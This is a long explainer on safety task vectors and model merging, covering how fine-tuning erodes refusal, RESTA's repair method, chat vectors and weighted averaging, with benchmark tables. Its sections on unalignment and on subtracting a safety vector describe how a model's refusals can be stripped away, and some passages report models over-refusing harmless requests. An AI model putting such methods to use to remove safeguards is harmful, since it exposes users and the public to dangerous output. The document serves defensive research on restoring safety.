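# Safety task vectors and safety-preserving model merging

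## What is a safety task vector?

A safety task vector, or safety vector, is the difference between the weights of two versions of a language model, one that refuses harmful requests and one that refuses fewer of them. It contains one number for each weight. Researchers add it to other models with the same architecture to restore refusals that later training has weakened.

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including dangerous instructions. Developers then train the base model on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, until it follows instructions and declines harmful requests, which is called refusal. The result is an aligned model, which companies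 usually release under a label such as "chat" or "instruct". A hospital or a software firm may train the aligned model further on its own material. This step is called fine-tuning, and it produces a fine-tuned model.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so the new matrix is θ = θ₀ + BA, where θ₀ is the frozen original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two factors of a rank-8 correction hold a total of 65,536. B usually starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged, and BA is added to the original weights afterwards, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. BA is the entire change that fine-tuning made to each matrix.

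### Harmless data can weaken refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, including Alpaca, which recurs throughout this literature. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers given the most harmful grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Openly harmful training data did far more damage (ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%), but the Alpaca result was more troubling because users who fine-tune on ordinary data are doing nothing wrong.

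Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, but they did not decide between the two explanations. They also tried mixing 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 22.1%, still well above its original 5.5%.

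Recent work still finds the effect, but its size depends heavily on the training method and settings. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its harmful response rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. They used a learning rate two and a half times as high as Qi and colleagues used for Llama, much smaller batches, and five passes over the data instead of one. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA on the same 100 examples, the harmful response rate was 2.4%, and it reached 44.8% only with 5,000 examples.

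In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw even less damage to refusal. They fine-tuned three newer models on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the average harmfulness of the answers stayed between 1.00 and 1.69 on a five-point scale where 1 is a clear refusal, close to the aligned models' level. Ordinary data therefore does not always weaken refusal. LoRA does not always protect refusal, either. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did.

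The damage is also easy to undo, at least in small models. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the harmful response rate back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and that fifty were enough after 5,000 examples. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning overrides the model's refusal mechanisms but leaves them mostly intact. If they are right, a modest correction to the weights could be enough to restore refusals. But brief retraining on safety examples also takes little compute, so safety vectors need to be compared against it.

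### Task vectors and their arithmetic

The correction takes its form from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a task vector as the weights after training on a task minus the weights before it:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

To apply a task vector τ to a model with weights θ, one computes θ_new = θ + λτ weight by weight, where λ is the scaling coefficient. Adding τ to the starting model with λ = 1 reproduces the trained model. A λ between 0 and 1 moves the weights part of the way there, a λ above 1 moves them past the trained model, and a negative λ moves the model away from what it learned in training, which Ilharco and colleagues call negation. One can also add several task vectors to one model in the hope of combining their skills.

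A safety vector applies the same subtraction to a safe model and a less safe counterpart. Take a toy model with three weights:

| Model or vector | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Less safe counterpart | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Safety vector (aligned minus counterpart) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Model fine-tuned on mathematics | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics task vector (fine-tuned minus aligned) | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
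| Fine-tuned model plus 0.5 × safety vector | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Mathematics training changed the second weight a lot and, as a side effect, moved the first and third back towards the less safe model. Adding half the safety vector returns the first weight to its aligned value and the third most of the way, while the second keeps its change from that training. A scaling coefficient of 1 would give weights of 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1, with the first and third slightly past their aligned values. Subtracting the safety vector from the aligned model gives the less safe model again.

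The example is contrived so that the safety vector is zero in exactly the weights that the mathematics training changed. In a real model, both kinds of training may change the same weights, and correcting the effect of one can then damage the effect of the other.

In their experiment most relevant to safety, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on highly toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Of a thousand passages the edited model wrote, 0.8% were toxic, down from 4.8% before the edit, and its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed (perplexity, where lower is better, rose from 16.4 to 16.9). A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. Training the model to do badly on toxic text also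 removed the toxicity, but it severely damaged the model's ability to handle ordinary language. Later researchers also subtracted task vectors to reduce social bias and hallucination, according to *Task Vector Bases* (2025).

Adding task vectors worked well in Ilharco and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. Models with two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialists, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. They observed that vectors from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and guessed that this is why the vectors interfere so little.

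### Why the models need a shared ancestor

All of these experiments used models derived from the same pretrained weights. Subtraction requires only that the two models have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. But the result is meaningful only if the paired weights also have the same function.

The order of the hidden units in a network layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places along with all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost surely settle on different orderings, so a unit that responds to dates in one may occupy the same position as a unit that responds to insults in the other, and averaging the two gives a unit that does neither job well. Fine-tuned copies of the same model avoid this problem because they inherit the order that pretraining fixed,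 as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

The technical name for the property that makes averaging possible is linear mode connectivity. Draw a straight line between the weights of two models:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α running from 0 to 1

Two models are linearly connected if the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, never rises much above that of the worse model anywhere on the straight line between their weights. Any rise above that level is called a loss barrier. Song and Zheng show that, for two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the models' average loss by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss surface can bend. Doubling the distance between the models therefore quadruples this bound. Models fine-tuned from the same base are close together because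 they share a long training history and differ only by a small final update. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) makes the same point but warns that this closeness does not guarantee a good merge for any given pair.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between LoRA fine-tunes of one model grew with training time but stayed moderate even for models trained well past the point of overfitting. Models without a shared ancestor can also be connected with almost no barrier, as Li (2026) showed for separately trained language models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The method first learns transformations that rearrange each model's weights without changing what it computes. Most work on safety vectors, however, uses models fine-tuned from the same ancestor.

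A low loss barrier is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Loss on general text or mathematics is a poor measure of refusal behavior, so a merged model could lose many of its refusals while its loss barely changes.

### How researchers score the results

The main measure is the harmful response rate, the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful requests. Papers also call it attack success rate, unsafety score or harmfulness. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) defines the underlying quantity as the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer, which a test estimates from a sample. These samples are often small. The 0.3% rate that Qi and colleagues measured for Llama before fine-tuning came from one harmful answer to 330 requests.

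A simple way to decide which answers count as harmful is to search for stock refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a successful attack, but this also counts evasive or nonsensical replies as harmful. The usual alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and grades the answer. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, while Guo and colleagues asked a smaller OpenAI model for a verdict of safe or unsafe. The choice of method matters a great deal. After one of the fine-tuning runs by Wang and colleagues, phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 94%, while the judge's average grade was 2.47 out of 5. Rates from papers with different judges are therefore not comparable, and it is usually safer to look at the change within one paper.

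A model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal and task skill. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and it is easy to miss because it depends on wording. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 3% of ordinary harmless instructions, but refused all 300 in another harmless set after the researchers put a single alarming keyword at the front of each. Task skill is performance on the job the model was fine-tuned for, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves.

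Papers often reuse the same test sets, and two of these sets share a source. Qi and colleagues drew their 330 requests from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) started from the same list when they wrote CatQA, which they describe in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | The 330 harmful requests of Qi and colleagues, 30 in each of 11 categories |
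| CatQA | 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, in English, Chinese and Vietnamese |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests within a standard framework for testing attacks on models |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe requests across many fine-grained topics, for measuring refusal |
| DirectHarm | Harmful instructions in plain words, with no trick to disguise them |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems, a test of task skill |
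| PubMedQA | Biomedical research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, a test of task skill |

### Repairing one model, or merging several

Researchers use safety vectors in two situations. The first is repair, in which someone has an aligned model and a fine-tuned version that refuses fewer harmful requests, and wants to restore the refusals without losing the new skill. RESTA, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, does this by adding a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights, as in the toy example.

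Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one, with little or no further training. The simplest merge is an average in which each model gets a mixing weight and the mixing weights sum to one. It is task arithmetic in another guise: averaging an aligned model with its fine-tuned descendant, with mixing weight α on the descendant, gives

(1 − α)θ_aligned + αθ_fine-tuned = θ_aligned + ατ

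which is the aligned model plus a scaled-down task vector. In the toy model an equal average comes to 0.95, −0.1 and 1.85, so the safety weights recover half of what they lost and the mathematics weight gives up half of what it gained. More elaborate recipes, TIES and DARE among them, discard part of each task vector before combining them. The ingredients of a merge may come from strangers who never checked what fine-tuning did to refusal, and whoever builds it has to keep the other models' changes from drowning out the safety training.

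## How is a safety vector made, and does adding it back restore refusal?

Making a safety vector means subtracting another model from the aligned model, so the main decision is which model to subtract. Ideally, that model would have the same skills as the aligned model and differ only in refusing less. In practice, it also differs in other ways, such as how well it holds a conversation or which language it defaults to. The vector includes these differences, so adding it to a damaged model adds them too.

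### Subtracting the base model

The most convenient model to subtract from an aligned model is its base model. Meta and several other companies publish both, so anyone can compute the difference without training or data. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave this difference its usual name. Huang and colleagues wanted a cheap way to make chat models in other languages. Developers who want a Chinese model often continue pretraining the base version of Llama-2 on Chinese text, which produces a fluent model with no chat or safety training. Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to models of this kind.

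Adding the chat vector made unsafe answers much rarer. One of the models tested was a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 with extra pretraining in Traditional Chinese and fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese instructions. It gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of the test prompts about insults and 37.5% of those about crime. With the vector added, these rates fell to 7.5% and 2.5%. Each topic had 200 prompts, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

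The vector also changed other behaviour. GPT-4's average grade for the same model's answers to general questions rose from 6.13 to 7.37 out of 10. In a sample conversation, the model recalled an earlier phrase, although its Chinese fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges. The vector also made models more likely to answer in English. Another Chinese model answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese with the chat vector added. Halving the vector's strength raised this to 99.9% but removed much of the safety, with the share of unsafe answers in the insults category rising from 2.5% to 47.5%.

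Researchers also use the same subtraction for purposes unrelated to safety. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) subtracts a pretrained model from its post-trained version to transfer reasoning skill to Japanese models. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) treats the chat vector as representing the capabilities a model gained after pretraining.

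Repair brings a further problem. A fine-tuned model descends from the aligned model, so it already contains one full dose of the chat vector. If c is the chat vector and τ the task vector from fine-tuning, then adding γc gives

θ_base + c + τ + γc = θ_base + (1 + γ)c + τ

which pushes all of the chat training, manners and language habits included, past the point where the developer stopped. Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected this version because the usual methods of preference training optimize helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference contains both. A better counterpart would be the model as it stood after instruction training and before safety training, but a developer who trains for both at once never has that model.

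The difference can still roughly show where safety training acted. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) use it to check which layers of a fine-tuned model have drifted, and *CSULoRA* (2026) uses it to decide which parts of a LoRA update to shrink. *CSULoRA* describes it as only a proxy, which may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with learning unrelated to safety.

### Subtracting a deliberately unsafe copy

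Bhardwaj and colleagues built their own unsafe counterpart by fine-tuning a copy of the aligned model on a small set of harmful questions paired with helpful answers, a step they call unalignment. They then subtracted the unsafe copy's weights from the aligned model's to get the safety vector. Two of them had found in earlier work that unalignment removes refusals while leaving helpfulness and general skill mostly in place. If so, the two models differ mainly in safety.

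The researchers trained the unsafe copy on only 100 questions and their answers. To get these, they fine-tuned the aligned model on English Alpaca, which weakened its refusals, and asked it the CatQA questions. GPT-4 marked which answers were unsafe, and the researchers sampled 100 of those questions, spread across the harm categories. They built one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and used each unchanged in every domain and test.

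*LSSF* (2026) uses the same recipe because breaking a model's safety takes far less data than building it. But a hundred harmful answers from one model will also resemble each other in length, format and tone, and the unsafe copy learns these traits too. Subtraction then puts the opposite traits into the safety vector. *LSSF* extracts low-rank components from the vector and adds only those to the fine-tuned model.

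The vector is also dangerous to share, because subtracting it from the aligned model recreates the unsafe copy. The research group declare-lab released RESTA's code and CatQA but withheld the vectors, the unalignment code and the harmful training data. Anyone testing RESTA independently therefore has to make a new unsafe copy from new data, which produces a somewhat different vector.

### Training an adapter on refusals

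A third method trains a LoRA adapter on harmful questions paired with refusals and uses the adapter's weight update, BA, as the safety vector. This is the same as subtracting the aligned model's weights from the weights of the aligned model plus the adapter. The vector therefore adds new refusal training, while the other two methods try to recover the original refusal training.

This method doesn't require anyone to write or store harmful answers. Djuhera and colleagues trained adapters on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples from a public safety dataset and kept the one that produced the fewest harmful answers. Because the adapter isn't specific to mathematics or medicine, they could train it once and use it with every fine-tuned model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applies the same method to models with strong reasoning skills, which safety training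 might make worse at mathematics, science and code. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that adapters trained only on refusals improved safety and preserved performance, and attributes this to the safety updates being nearly perpendicular to the model's existing ones.

A model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse too much. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes adapters trained to make an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse harmful political requests. The refusal data caused over-refusal, so the researchers had to mix in examples of ordinary compliance.

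| Safety vector | What it takes to make | What else it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model minus base model | Two published models, no training | Instruction following, conversation skills, a pull towards English |
| Aligned model minus unsafe copy | About 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, one short training run | Traces of the style of those answers |
| Adapter trained on refusals | A few hundred to a few thousand safe answers, one short training run | A tendency to refuse harmless requests |

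### The derivation of RESTA

RESTA (short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic") uses the unsafe copy. Its derivation begins with the task vector τ that fine-tuning adds to the aligned model:

θ_fine-tuned = θ_aligned + τ

Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that τ is the sum of two changes. One is an ideal change, τ_ideal, which teaches the task and leaves safety alone. The other is a step backwards along the safety vector v:

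τ = τ_ideal − λv

Here λ is the unknown amount of safety that fine-tuning removed, a positive number, and the scaling coefficient is γ. Write θ_ideal for the aligned model plus τ_ideal, which is the model that the user wanted all along. Then

θ_fine-tuned = θ_ideal − λv

and adding γv gives the repaired model:

θ_repaired = θ_ideal − (λ − γ)v

The remaining error is (λ − γ) times the safety vector, so it vanishes when γ equals λ. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage in place, and a larger one overcorrects, which may make the model refuse harmless requests. Nobody can measure λ directly, and it presumably differs between fine-tuned models, but Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

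### Damage that lies off the vector

The algebra is correct, but any task vector τ fits the equation τ = τ_ideal − λv, because one can pick any λ and define τ_ideal as τ + λv. The derivation also needs the empirical claim that, for some λ, τ_ideal does not change refusal.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety vector is (1, 0), and fine-tuning moves the weights by (−0.4, 0.3). Adding the safety vector with γ = 0.4 gives

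(−0.4, 0.3) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.3)

The first weight is back at its aligned value, and the second is still 0.3 away. If that 0.3 is only what the model learned about mathematics, the repair is perfect. If it also makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests, no value of γ will remove it, because γ changes only the first weight. With γ = 1, the drift becomes (0.6, 0.3), which leaves the model farther from the aligned model than it was before the repair.

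The same holds for billions of weights. The γ that cancels the most drift is −(τ·v)/(v·v), where the dot means multiplying the two vectors weight by weight and adding up the products. The part of the drift perpendicular to v remains. In the example, the drift has length 0.5 and the remaining part has length 0.3, so the best γ leaves 60% of the distance.

The opposite error is also possible. Some of the −0.4 may have been useful to the task, in which case cancelling it would make the model worse at that task.

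Test scores cannot easily show whether the assumption holds. A harmful response rate reduces a model's behavior to one number, and a large enough push along v might return that number to its original value while the other damage remains. The model at (0.6, 0.3) might refuse as many requests as the aligned model at (0, 0), though perhaps not the same ones. Checking this would require comparing which requests each model refuses, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not report that comparison.

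### How much refusal came back

The RESTA paper tested its method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned separately on five datasets: Alpaca in Chinese, Hindi and English, a set of coding instructions, and GSM8K for mathematics. The Chinese and Hindi sets held about 50,000 examples each, mixed with another 50,000 in English to preserve the model's English. Each model was trained once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and the matching safety vector, scaled by half, was then added. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 2.18% of CatQA's 550 English questions.

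| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.03% | 14.98% | 28.87% | 7.09% |
| Hindi | 21.16% | 6.20% | 8.04% | 1.27% |
| English | 33.21% | 13.54% | 33.98% | 9.38% |
| Code | 46.39% | 20.93% | 26.98% | 3.85% |
| Mathematics | 31.07% | 10.46% | 12.91% | 1.82% |
| Average | 33.57% | 13.22% | 22.16% | 4.68% |

Adding the vector made every fine-tuned model safer. On average it undid about 65% of the damage after LoRA and 87% after full fine-tuning, with damage measured as the rise above 2.18%. The LoRA model trained on code still answered a fifth of the harmful questions. LoRA did more harm than full fine-tuning here, whereas Guo and colleagues found the opposite with their 100 Alpaca examples.

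The differences between domains are consistent with λ varying. With full fine-tuning, the repaired Hindi and mathematics models ended slightly below the original rate, so a coefficient of 0.5 was probably at least as large as they needed. It was too small for the LoRA models. When Bhardwaj and colleagues raised γ for a model trained on Chinese Alpaca, its safety score roughly matched the original model's by γ = 1, so the small coefficient caused part of the shortfall in that case.

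The pattern was much the same on three other English test sets. HarmfulQA covers 98 subtopics, and the researchers used two questions from each. AdversarialQA contains instructions to do something harmful, such as writing a script that exploits a software flaw. DangerousQA contains toxic questions built around adjectives such as "racist" and "illegal". The researchers used about 200 prompts from each of these two sets. The figures here are averages over the five domains.

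| Test set | Original model | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA | 1.53% | 18.21% | 5.85% | 10.60% | 1.54% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.51% | 29.74% | 10.28% | 16.49% | 3.57% |
| DangerousQA | 1.51% | 7.83% | 2.46% | 5.69% | 0.75% |

For full fine-tuning on AdversarialQA and DangerousQA, Bhardwaj and colleagues report lower averages than the table does (12.03% falling to 2.59%, and 4.84% falling to 0.65%). Their averages do not match their own figures for the five domains, so the table gives the means of those figures. In their abstract, they report a harmful response rate of 5.1% across the three sets after LoRA and repair, but that is for RESTA combined with DARE, and RESTA alone averages 6.2%. They point out that the rate on DangerousQA after full fine-tuning and repair is lower than the original model's. The margin is small,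 because the original model's 1.51% is about three harmful answers in 200.

They also ran CatQA in Chinese and Vietnamese, where the vector helped but left far more harmful answers than in English.

### What it cost in task skill

The researchers gave each model one test in its own domain. The tests for the three Alpaca models were multiple-choice and covered everyday reasoning and whether one sentence follows from another. The test for the code model was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the test for the mathematics model was GSM8K. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

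| Domain and test | Original model | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (XCOPA) | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi (XNLI) | 35.62 | 41.49 | 40.64 | 43.17 | 42.97 |
| English (COPA) | 87 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 11.59 | 15.85 | 14.63 | 18.29 | 17.68 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.74 | 26.38 | 26.38 | 31.39 | 31.84 |

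The repair lowered scores by 0 to 1.22 points with LoRA and by at most 0.61 points with full fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues report average losses of 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning, relative to the fine-tuned models' scores. In points, these averages are 0.77 and 0.07. LoRA training had raised scores by an average of 4.07 points, so the repair removed about a fifth of that gain. It removed almost none of the gain from full fine-tuning.

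These tests are somewhat coarse. The largest loss, on HumanEval after LoRA, is two programming problems out of 164. XNLI has three answer choices, so guessing would score about 33%. The original model scores 35.62% in Hindi, which is barely better. Three of the five domains train a model to follow open-ended instructions, which a multiple-choice test does not measure. The researchers also did not test over-refusal, the most likely side effect of a vector that adds refusals.

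Djuhera and colleagues later found much larger losses with RESTA. It lowered the score of their Llama-2 model fine-tuned on PubMedQA from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to the 55.2% the model had scored before fine-tuning.

### The test questions and the judge

The main result has an obvious weakness because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from CatQA, which was also the main test. This means the vector may already have been built from up to 18% of the test questions. The researchers chose questions that a fine-tuned model had answered harmfully and trained an unsafe copy on them to make the vector, so it might work especially well against those questions.

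Results on the other test sets suggest that this mattered little. The vector worked about as well or better on them, whereas a vector mostly fitted to CatQA should have done worse. After LoRA, it cut the average harmful response rate by 61% on CatQA and by 65% to 69% on the three other sets. After full fine-tuning, it cut the rate by 79% on CatQA and by 78% to 87% on the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in the other sets may overlap with CatQA's, but they describe HarmfulQA's topics as separate.

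The choice of judge is a more serious concern because GPT-4 both graded the answers and picked out the unsafe ones used to train the unsafe copy. Any kind of harmful answer that GPT-4 tends to miss would be missing from both the vector and the score. GPT-4's content filter also blocked it from grading some answers, which the researchers left out of the count. They found that the blocked cases overlapped heavily between models, so the comparison between models is probably fair, but the rates may leave out some of the worst questions. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and also measured fewer harmful answers from Llama-2 after RESTA, so the improvement is unlikely to exist only in GPT-4's grading.

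Bhardwaj and colleagues also left out two useful comparisons. The first is adding a random vector of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues did, which would have shown how much of RESTA's effect depends on the safety vector's direction. The second is briefly retraining the model on safety examples, which took as few as ten examples in Guo and colleagues' later tests. RESTA needs 100 harmful examples and a training run to make its vector, so it saves work over retraining only when one vector repairs several models.

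## How strongly should the safety vector be applied?

Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ, the strength of the safety vector, to 0.5 for every model they repaired. A different value would have made each model either safer or better at its task, and possibly made it refuse harmless requests. Choosing a value requires measuring safety, task performance and refusal of harmless requests at several strengths, but published sweeps rarely measure more than two of these.

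### Reading a trade-off curve

Researchers measure the effect of the coefficient by building a series of models with gradually higher coefficients and testing each for task skill and harmful response rate. The trade-off curve connects these models in order of coefficient, with skill on the horizontal axis and harmful response rate on the vertical axis. The fine-tuned model usually sits at the top right (skilled but unsafe) and the aligned model at the bottom left (safe but less skilled). The goal is a model at the bottom right, which is both skilled and safe.

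Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 70 on its task and answers 30% of harmful requests, while the aligned model scores 60 and answers none. If each reduction in harmful answers lowered the task score proportionally, the curve would be a straight line, and a model halfway along it would score 65 and answer 15%. A curve that sags towards the bottom right is better because the model loses less skill for the same gain in safety. For example, a model that scores 69 and answers 5% gives up a tenth of the skill gained from fine-tuning and removes five sixths of the harmful answers.

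Some dots are bad choices because another dot is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining dots form the Pareto front, and choosing among them depends on how much skill a user would give up for fewer harmful answers. Small differences between neighbouring dots may be noise.

### Adding a vector or averaging two models

RESTA adds a scaled vector on top of the fine-tuned model. The alternative is to average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. Under RESTA's assumption that fine-tuning changes the weights by τ_ideal − λv, the two operations give

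adding: θ_aligned + τ_ideal − (λ − γ)v

averaging: θ_aligned + ατ_ideal − αλv

where α is the fine-tuned model's mixing weight. Adding the vector leaves the task learning whole and cancels some of the safety damage. Averaging shrinks both by the same factor.

That makes averaging look worse, but it has two advantages. It needs no safety vector, so it cannot introduce that vector's flaws, and it also shrinks damage in directions outside the safety vector, which no value of γ can repair. In addition, a model's behavior need not change in proportion to its weights. If half of the weight change is enough to produce most of the new skill but too little to break refusal, the averaged model keeps most of the skill and recovers the refusals. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

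An average with α between 0 and 1 lies on the line between two existing models, but γ has no upper limit, so a large value can move the weights beyond those of any model the developer trained.

### RESTA's sweep

Bhardwaj and colleagues published a sweep of γ only for their Chinese Alpaca model. At γ = 1, it was about as safe as the original Llama-2, and its task performance had stayed close to its starting level. Doubling γ from the 0.5 they used elsewhere would therefore have made this model much safer with little loss of task performance. They chose 0.5 because it worked stably across tasks, suggested that users tune it for each task, and said they didn't run more sweeps because of their budget.

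The flat task line is weaker evidence than it looks because XCOPA, the Chinese skill test, is multiple-choice and gives a model little occasion to refuse. CatQA contains only harmful questions. The sweep had no test for refusals of harmless requests, so a model that had started refusing ordinary Chinese requests could still score very well on both.

### Averaging a model with its earlier self

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested a simple weighted average of the aligned and fine-tuned weights, (1 − α)θ_aligned + αθ_fine-tuned, which needs no safety data and no training beyond the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on four harmless tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. For each task they tried α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1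 and kept the value with the best task score on held-out examples, without considering safety. They used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to judge the answers to harmful requests.

The table gives averages over three training runs. Reasoning and code scores are percentages, and the other two measure similarity to reference answers on a scale up to 1. Before fine-tuning, the harmful response rates on HEx-PHI were 1.22% for Llama, 0% for Gemma and 9.09% for Qwen.

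| Model and task | Skill, aligned | Skill, fine-tuned | Skill, merged | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.30 | 67.84 | 69.23 | 12.41% | 6.38% |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 38.85% | 4.06% |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.63 | 74.19 | 75.32 | 11.67% | 4.27% |
| Llama-3-8B, tools | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.927 | 3.45% | 2.44% |
| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | 28.98 | 39.16 | 40.07 | 0.51% | 0.00% |
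| Gemma-2-2B, medical | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.524 | 1.92% | 1.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 51.96 | 52.63 | 53.04 | 5.76% | 3.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, tools | 0.728 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.16 | 65.94 | 66.96 | 17.88% | 12.32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 0.527 | 0.575 | 0.572 | 12.42% | 11.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 85.89 | 88.06 | 89.37 | 7.98% | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tools | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 8.08% | 9.39% |

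The averaged model was safer than the fine-tuned model in ten of the twelve cases and more skilled in nine. Fine-tuning had probably gone on too long, since Farn and colleagues found that the models did better early in training than after the full three passes over the data. Averaging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama had lost.

The size of the repair varies widely. It removed over 90% of the damage that medical training did to Llama's refusals, and about half of the damage from reasoning training. Qwen's code and tools models had no damage to repair on HEx-PHI. Some of HEx-PHI's harm categories showed no improvement.

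Choosing α by task score alone is risky. Farn and colleagues also merged the medical Llama model by spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, again keeping the α with the best task score. The SLERP model scored only slightly higher than the plain average on the task (0.579 against 0.574) but kept most of the safety damage, answering 24.26% of the harmful requests against 4.06%. The arc and the line nearly coincide for two models this close together, so the difference probably comes mostly from α, although the tables don't list the chosen values.

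The baselines were dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting overfitting that don't use safety data. Dropout made Llama's reasoning model much less safe, with a rate of 35.96%. Farn and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks and did not count refusals of harmless requests. An average with the aligned model seems less likely to over-refuse than a model pushed along a safety vector, because it stays between two models that users already know, but this is only a presumption.

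### Adding the chat vector to a domain expert

MergeAlign, from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, starts from a different kind of model. Its experts in medicine and finance come from further pretraining of the Llama-3-8B base model, so they never had safety training to lose. The method adds two task vectors to the base:

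θ_merged = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_aligned

where τ_domain is the expert minus the base and τ_aligned is Llama-3-8B-Instruct minus the base. Thakkar and colleagues call this interpolation, but nothing sums to one. It amounts to adding the whole chat vector to the expert. Unlike a fine-tuned chat model, these experts had no chat training yet, so a coefficient of 1 gives them exactly one dose.

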